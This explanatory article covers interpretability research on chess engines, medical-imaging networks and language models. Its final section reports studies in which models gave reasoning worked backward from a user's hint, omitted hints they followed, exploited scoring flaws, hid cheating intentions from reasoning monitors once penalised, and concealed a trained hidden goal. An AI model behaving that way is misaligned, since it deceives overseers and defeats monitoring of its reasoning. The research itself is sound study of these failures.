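Finally, they trained a simple program to predict from Leela's activations the square where the third move would end. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The comparison matters because researchers can find clear features even in language models with random weights.

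This is strong evidence that Leela's apparent intuition includes look-ahead, at least on difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position, and they could not describe exactly how it does so. Their selection also favoured puzzles with a piece sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a network's learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead, so that it chooses the wrong move even when the look-ahead is working.

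Internal look-ahead is more limited than AlphaZero's search. The network applies the same 15 layers to every position, easy or hard, while a search can continue as long as time allows. A programmer can also print every line of play the search examined, whereas researchers had to intervene on Leela's activations to detect the rook move in its look-ahead.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

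AlphaZero never saw a game between people, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Been Kim of Google DeepMind, searched the network for concepts that people lacked and taught some of them to four grandmasters to see whether people could learn them.

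They treated a concept as a pattern of activation that helps to explain a plan, and selected concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a pattern, involving as few units as possible, that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. For plans that prevent something, they looked for a pattern that was weaker.
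3. They tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions, and the researchers tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They checked whether the concept was new. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

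Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect, however, because it compares positions that arise in games. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because opponents usually prevent it.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have been world champions or ranked among the world's strongest players. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and different players received different concepts.

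The players first solved the puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
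| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is suggestive but weak. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. (The standard error measures how much such an average is likely to vary by chance.) That standard error seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula, so the average gain is less certain than reported.

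The players may also have learned only that these puzzles tend to have surprising answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it affects top players less because such players look for unobvious moves anyway. For the student network, the researchers ruled out a similar explanation by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters studying unrelated positions would have provided the same control, but very few people play at this level.

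### What the players could say

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, which makes up for the seemingly wasted move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved to h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

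After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and accurately explained that the pawn on h6 would give White a target to attack. Another puzzle for the same concept involved advancing a pawn in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

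The grandmasters could therefore say why particular moves worked, but it is much less clear that anyone could say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, but they accept that their descriptions may not capture it fully. A chess teacher could also find many plans hard to describe fully. If the players learned the concept, they seem to have learned it tacitly, by studying examples, much as an apprentice learns a skill from someone who can't fully describe it.

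On another concept, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space, while the grandmaster was concerned about a pawn White had already lost. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that these players fell back on familiar strategies, which would mean they could recognise an idea without trusting it enough to play it.

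### When to trust a chess intuition

Kahneman and Klein argued that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess meets the first condition about as well as any human activity. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and each game has a clear result.

The result of a game is nevertheless poor feedback on a single move, since a player can make a mistake and still win. AlphaZero received better feedback because its search tested the network's suggestions in every position it played. Its training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. Human players also get feedback on individual moves when they analyse games with a coach or a chess program, but no one can study billions of positions. In the experiment, each grandmaster had AlphaZero's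 analysis of only 12 or 16 positions.

AlphaZero trained only against itself, so it had no opportunity to learn which positions people find difficult. In one endgame puzzle, it chose a pawn move that led directly to a draw. The grandmaster who saw this move called it "practically definitely a wrong move". Several other moves also led to a draw with best play, but they would have given the opponent a chance to go wrong, at no risk. AlphaZero correctly rated the position as a draw, but its choice of move was not a good guide for a player who wanted to win.

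### Solutions that nobody understands

Few fields have chess's fixed rules and ready supply of puzzles. In November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book about AI and science by the journalist Grace Huckins. The excerpt describes how Kim now sees this work. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the excerpt, reports that Kim showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how they worked. After a personal crisis over this result, Kim stopped trying to describe whole networks and decided to pass on at least part of what the networks had learned.

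The idea of teaching through puzzles comes from the psychology of education. A pupil's "zone of proximal development" is what the pupil can do with help but not yet alone. Kim's team chose top grandmasters because AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to fall in this zone for them than for weaker players.

According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a skill they couldn't explain to their colleagues. Medicine may be an intermediate case, since doctors have learned to recognise signs in scans that networks used first. Kim still considers the work urgent. She wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

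Huckins also interviewed Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn expects computers will soon produce solutions to physics problems that physicists can't understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He finds this unacceptable because, in his view, the whole purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. He thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

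Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* observes that chess players trust chess programs even when the moves make no sense to them, because the programs are much stronger than people. It also gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works. In both cases, a record of good results justifies the trust. Physicists could use a solution that works in the same way, even if they can't understand it, but this would not give them the understanding Krenn wants.

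### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a stronger justification than a record of good results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how far the actual number of primes (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves) can stray from mathematicians' estimates.

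Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes Alpöge choosing directions to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude's role grew over time, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

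Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical reasoning that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, starts from basic axioms and checks that each step follows from what came before.

One rule a proof checker can apply is that "if A, then B" and "A" together give "B". If a proof contains the statements "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" and "12 is divisible by 4", the checker accepts "12 is even" as a further line because it fits the rule. If the proof instead used "12 is even" to conclude "12 is divisible by 4", the checker would reject the step because it doesn't fit the rule. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would also show that 6 is divisible by 4. The checker needs no intuition about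 numbers, because it only compares each step with the rules.

### Checking the right statement

A proof can pass every such check and still prove the wrong thing, so people have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Suppose someone miswrote the Riemann hypothesis so that it covered only a region where the function has no zeros. The claim that every zero in that region lies on the line would then be true, because there would be no zeros to contradict it, but it would imply nothing about prime numbers.

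Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this formal statement. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces. They had used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

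They also considered whether Lean itself might contain an error. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and an error in one is unlikely to be present in the others. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added assumption such as the Riemann hypothesis itself.

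A much shorter version of the proof, 76,000 lines long, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Justified without being explained

A result can be fully justified even if nobody knows how someone came to think of it. Suppose a friend says that 8,051 is 83 × 97. One multiplication shows whether this is true, and the answer is equally certain whether the friend calculated it, remembered it or guessed. Finding the factors yourself would take longer, because you would have to try many possible divisors.

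Claude's proof is a far larger example. Nobody can say which of Claude's features and circuits led it to combine the mathematical methods that solved the problem. Even tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to the one-word answer "Austin" was difficult. But the Lean checkers don't use this information. They would treat the proof the same way if a person had written it, or if it were the only success in a thousand attempts. The network that makes suggestions doesn't have to be reliable if a reliable checker can reject the bad ones.

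Mathematicians can be certain of the proof before they understand it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said shortly after the proof's release that no human understood it yet. Alpöge also admitted that he did not understand all of its arguments. Every step was explicit, but the proof was too long to read, like the enormous decision trees that reproduce neural networks.

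This is close to the situation Krenn fears in physics, although mathematicians at least know the result is true. They can also study the proof, since all its steps are available, and Rubinstein soon published a draft explanation of its methods. At 50 lines to a page, the code would fill about 340,000 pages, so researchers are trying to turn it into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. Krenn hopes for the same kind of work in physics.

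### Where there is no checker

Few of the judgements people want from networks can be checked as completely as a proof. Even in chess, most positions have too many continuations for a program to try them all, although it can confirm that a move forces checkmate in two by trying every reply. AlphaZero's search usually has to stop at positions where the game is still undecided, and the network rates those positions. The search therefore tests the network's judgement partly by relying on that same judgement. This makes its play much stronger, but it doesn't prove that a move is best.

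Scientists can check a network's predictions by experiment. An experiment covers only the cases they try, whereas a proof about prime numbers covers every case. Doctors can compare a pneumonia patient's predicted risk with what happens, but the outcome also depends on the treatment they choose. This is why asthma appeared to protect against death in the hospital records.

A lender has even less evidence for checking its decisions. A program can check the neuron's arithmetic but can't confirm that an applicant the lender refused would have failed to repay.

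## Medical scans: predictions from signs that doctors had not noticed

Neural networks could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Doctors who examine such images every day could not make either prediction. Researchers could easily check the networks' predictions because the right answers were already in the patients' records.

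### Sex from a photograph of the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained networks on about 1.8 million retinal photographs of 284,335 people. Some were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest were patients of an American eye-screening service, most of whom had diabetes. The researchers wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from these photographs, because a retinal photograph shows blood vessels and doesn't require a blood sample.

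When tested on people they had not trained on, the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the British group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. They were much worse at identifying smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

The researchers then made heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. For predictions of sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map doesn't show which feature of the disc matters. It could be the disc's size, its colour or the vessels that cross it. The maps also came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones that scored 0.97.

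### Race from an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99. On X-rays from a different hospital, the AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients were between 0.91 and 0.98. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

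The researchers tried to find the clue by elimination. They checked how well some factors predicted race without the image. They removed others and checked whether a network could still predict race from what was left.

| Suspected clue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
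| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from all four, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.95 for Black patients |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of the X-ray, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 for Black patients |

None of these factors predicts race nearly as well as the X-ray. But when the researchers trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. They list this figure in a table but don't discuss it. Disease may have been a more useful clue than the other tests suggest, or the balanced training set may have been too small.

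They also degraded the images. One filter kept only the broad areas of light and dark, and networks trained on the results did well until the blurring was obvious. Another kept only edges and fine texture. Networks trained on those images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that prediction held up less well when only the test images were blurred. The AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. A network has to train on degraded images to learn to use whatever clues remain, and this one had trained on normal X-rays. Together, the two results suggest that an X-ray contains several clues to race, some in its broad shapes and some in its texture.

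The clues are also spread across the picture. Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made almost no difference. A network trained on a single square from the top row scored 0.87 or 0.88, compared with about 0.91 when only one square was missing. A network trained on the bottom middle square scored 0.60. After all these tests, the team could not name any feature that explained the predictions.

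### Finding signs in the eye and teaching them

A group in Vancouver had more success with the retina. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network as a source of ideas, then tested the ideas on photographs the network had never processed:

1. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes. With only 3,306 training images, its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.
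2. They studied heat maps and used a program to alter photographs so that the network's answer became more strongly "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick lines like blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine statistically significant differences.
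4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper part of the retina on the side nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

The last step was necessary because some differences in a small sample are due to chance. In the first 100 photographs, male eyes averaged 50 more vessel branches than female eyes. In the next 400, the gap was 16, and the difference in optic disc size, which had looked large at first, was no longer significant.

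Each of the five signs is weak. The strongest is the number of branching points, which averaged 349 in men and 333 in women but varied widely within each sex. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

The researchers then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists (eye doctors) and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw a man's and a woman's retinal photographs side by side and had to pick the man's. The lesson took about 15 minutes and described the signs, then gave 50 practice pairs with the right answers.

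| Group | Correct before the lesson | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The AUC measures how often a network would choose correctly between two photographs, so these scores are directly comparable with the networks'. After the lesson, people did about as well as the Vancouver network on its harder test set. Their score was about a third of the way from guessing to the 97% that Google's network achieved.

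The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals take years to master. When researchers identified a useful feature and described it to beginners, the beginners soon did as well as the professionals. The professionals' knowledge was therefore tacit only because nobody had yet put it into words.

Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, these participants received a description of what to look for. But we can't tell how much the description helped, because everyone also practised with feedback, and no comparison group practised without the description. The study also doesn't show that the network relied on the five signs. The signs are real differences between male and female eyes, but the researchers did not alter them one at a time in a photograph to see whether the network's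 prediction changed.

Most of what Google's network detects therefore remains unidentified. Delavari and colleagues mention a Japanese-led study by Yamashita and others that compared about 40 measurements of the retina. It reached 77.9% accuracy by combining the useful ones, but did not correct for the false positives that so many comparisons can produce. The University of British Columbia reports that the Vancouver group has since trained a network on nearly 3,000 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the heat maps for women highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, while those for men highlighted the optic disc and outer vessels. These maps suggest where to look for further signs but don't identify any. A 2026 study of the retina and sex, *Association between fundus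 sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive.

### Clues to race in how the image was made

Later research has identified some of the clues in X-rays, and several have little to do with the body. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews the evidence. One team predicted race using only the number of pixels at each brightness, without their positions in the image. Another found that the patient's position relative to the machine was a major contributor. This finding casts doubt on the assumption by Gichoya's team that staff at the Boston and Stanford hospitals took X-rays the same way regardless of the patient's race.

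In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes how they differ. When they used it to compare X-rays from different racial groups, it also described differences in how staff had taken the images rather than in anatomy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the system's top answer scored 47% on test sets where radiologists had confirmed the real difference.

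Heart scans provide stronger evidence that the clues can lie outside the organ doctors are examining. Lee (2025), in *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans*, describes a network that predicted with up to 96% accuracy whether patients identified as Black or White. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the networks relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and that accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds at other institutions but could not reliably predict race. Their limited success with race came from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

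Brightness and position contribute to the chest X-ray result, but nobody has shown that a combination of known clues fully explains the AUC of 0.98.

### Does a diagnostic network use race?

The concern is that a network trained to find disease may also detect race, and that this may affect its diagnoses. Predicting race is not dangerous in itself, since hospitals usually know their patients' race. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether race could be predicted from the activations of a network trained to detect disease. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86.

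Sutariya and Petersen did the same with a more carefully prepared network and scored only 0.64. They used only front and back views, one X-ray per patient, and a test set balanced by disease and race. When they cropped the images to a box around the lungs, the score on another hospital's X-rays fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnosis stayed almost as accurate. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the score to 0.57 but made diagnosis clearly worse.

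These scores measure how much information about race is present in a network, not how much the network uses. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found that the activations of networks that had learned to measure breast density contained about the same amount of information about race whether or not their training images had included patients of different races. The information seems to come with any good general description of an image. Sutariya and Petersen cite a similar finding for chest X-rays, where networks trained to diagnose disease contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs.

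Researchers can't settle the question by changing race in an X-ray the way they could have changed "asthma" in the pneumonia records, because they don't know everything in the image they would have to change.

They can still compare results between groups. Earlier research found that X-ray networks missed disease more often in Black patients, but Sutariya and Petersen note that such gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 117 chest X-ray models, attributes the group differences it found to using one cut-off score for everybody. Suppose a model reports disease in anyone who scores above 50. In one racial group, sick patients score 60 and healthy patients 40, while in another, sick patients score 48 and healthy patients 28. The scores separate sick patients from healthy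 ones perfectly within each group, but the model misses every sick patient in the second. A cut-off of 38 for the second group would fix this, but the hospital would then be openly using race to interpret the scores.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London concludes that where doctors don't understand the causes well, testing a model's accuracy is more important than explaining how it works, and that a general preference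 for simpler, less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

London also says that hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it, and that those tests should include data from varied settings and trials that measure patients' health. Other philosophers reply that patients may do better with a less accurate model that doctors can interpret. Trials of the kind London asks for could test this.

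Google's network predicted from retinal photographs who would have a serious heart problem within five years with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as a standard European risk calculator (0.72). But a patient's age alone gives 0.66, and the network can estimate age from the retina, so much of its success may come from information doctors already have. Researchers can test this without explaining the network, by adding the photograph to the usual information and checking whether predictions improve.

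A network that is accurate in one hospital may be less accurate in another, and Poplin and colleagues tested theirs only on new people from the two sources that had supplied its training data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a different network whose accuracy fell from 86.5% on UK Biobank photographs to 78.6% at an eye hospital. At the hospital, it was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes but only 69.4% on eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* reports that networks for detecting pneumonia did far better at the hospitals that supplied their training data than elsewhere. These results support London's demand for tests in varied settings, which a single accuracy figure from one hospital can't meet.

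The ability to predict race from X-rays carries over well between hospitals, so a diagnostic network that misused it could do so in many of them. Banerjee and colleagues warn that radiologists would not notice even if the network misdiagnosed every Black patient, because they can't see race in the X-ray. Overall accuracy could also hide the problem. If a network is right for 95% of 900 White patients and 60% of 100 Black patients, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%.

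London's approach can deal with this objection if hospitals test the network on each group separately, which would reveal the gap even if no one knew how the network detects race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such tests by race, sex and age. Correcting the network would be harder, because it has no single term for race that could be deleted like the additive model's term for asthma.

Hospitals can run these tests only for groups that they record consistently and in sufficient numbers. Gichoya and colleagues had to leave out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the hospitals had recorded them in different ways.

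## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones it acted on

People can ask a language model for its reasons, which they can't do with a network that reads X-rays. The model will usually give some, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. For example, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separately calculated last digit.

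Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It would have learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, which usually describe carrying. But it had to learn to produce the totals directly, without any text describing how a network might do that. The suggestion fits how pretraining works, because training on text rewards an explanation for resembling what people write and doesn't compare it with the network's activations.

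Someone checking the arithmetic in Claude's explanation would have found no mistake, because carrying the 1 is a correct method and gives 95.

### Real working and invented working

Claude gave that explanation after it had answered. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. There is more reason to think this text is faithful, because the model reads it while writing the rest, so the steps can affect the answer, though they do so only in some cases.

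Lindsey and colleagues traced one problem in which Claude had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. Claude wrote that the root was 0.8 and the answer was 4. Features for the square root of 64 were active at the step that required the root, so the written working matched a real calculation.

They then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily work out, and added that the user had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and agreed with the user's answer. The trace showed that Claude had got the 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4, through the multiplication by 5 that came next. The cosine is actually about 0.755, and five times that is 3.78, which rounds down to the correct answer of 3.

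The two written calculations are almost identical. Both give 0.8 and multiply it by 5 to get 4. Only the trace shows that one of them was worked backwards from the answer.

Without a hint, Claude sometimes produced a number for the cosine and wrote that it had calculated it. Anthropic found no sign of a calculation in these cases, but its method captures only part of what Claude computes and could have missed one. The evidence is stronger for the case with the hint, where the researchers could see the path from the user's 4 to the 0.8.

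### How often written reasoning omits a hint

Another team at Anthropic measured how common such omissions are, without looking inside the models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or code that appears to contain the marking scheme. If a model chose B without the hint and C with it, the hint had very probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

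Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, they trained a model in six environments where a flaw in the scoring let it earn full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

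In these tests, a model can easily leave the hint out of its stated reasoning, because it can follow the hint in a single step without writing about it. A problem that takes many steps is harder to solve without writing, because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next word. If the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, it is more likely to have relied on them.

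Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Penalising a model for what it writes about a shortcut rewards it for hiding the shortcut as much as for avoiding it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had found something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised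 a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

### Models that describe themselves correctly

Models can be right about themselves even when they have no human explanation to copy, although Claude was wrong about how it adds. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, such as between flats, using randomly chosen weights for each quality. One version might learn to count natural light three times as heavily as quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each quality mattered to them, their answers correlated with the weights they had learned.

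The researchers then trained the models on correct answers to such questions about some kinds of decision. The models' reports also improved for other kinds, including decisions the experiment had not taught them to make. The skill of describing one's own decisions therefore seems partly general.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found something similar for habits in *Tell Me About Yourself*. Models trained to prefer risky bets described themselves as fond of risk. A model trained to write insecure code produced the sentence "The code I write is insecure." Again, the training examples contained the behaviour but no description of it.

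These reports are accurate, but we can't tell from their accuracy how the models arrived at them. A model could imagine a few pairs of flats, notice which it would choose from each, and infer that light matters most. Someone who watched its choices could infer the same thing. A report reached this way would be just as useful to a customer, but it would not show that the model has any direct access to its own weights.

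Models can also leave out information they could report. Anthropic studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the programs that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when they asked about it, even though internal features representing the goal were active.

An activation oracle is a second language model that takes the first one's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language, so it does not rely on the first model's willingness to answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025). The oracles could recover facts and tendencies that further training had put into a model, even when the text that model was processing contained no sign of them. But an oracle has also learned to produce plausible sentences, and Gurnee and colleagues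 warn that methods of this kind may confabulate, giving descriptions with no basis in the activations. A wrong answer from an oracle would be, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, a post-hoc explanation that does not match what happened inside the model.

### What a model has ready to say

Researchers can test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state by changing that state and checking whether the reports change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called concept injection. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept to the model's activations while it reads an unrelated text, then asks whether it notices anything unusual. If the model names the concept, it can't have got it from the text. The study concludes that models have a limited form of introspective awareness, though even the best of them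 detected the injected concept only about 20% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues then asked which of its contents a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these changes over a thousand texts to get one pattern per word, so the pattern for "soccer" reflects the model's general readiness to mention soccer rather than the word's role in any one sentence. They call the space these patterns form the J-space. At any moment, about 25 of the patterns are active above chance, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

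In one test, researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the "soccer" pattern was strong, and Claude answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" patterns and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude now reported that it had thought of rugby.

The J-space holds only a small part of what a model represents about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space, and found that only 6% to 7% of its variation lay inside. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the outside part.

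Anthropic writes in a post for general readers that if you ask Claude what it's thinking about, it will tell you what is in the J-space. This is a fair summary of the sport experiment, but what Claude reports may not be what produced its behaviour, and another of the experiments shows how the two can differ.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish with various tasks. Each time, they exchanged the patterns for "Spanish" and "French".

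| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

After the exchange, Claude called the passage French but continued it in Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. Claude keeps writing in the right language without relying on the part of the network that names the language.

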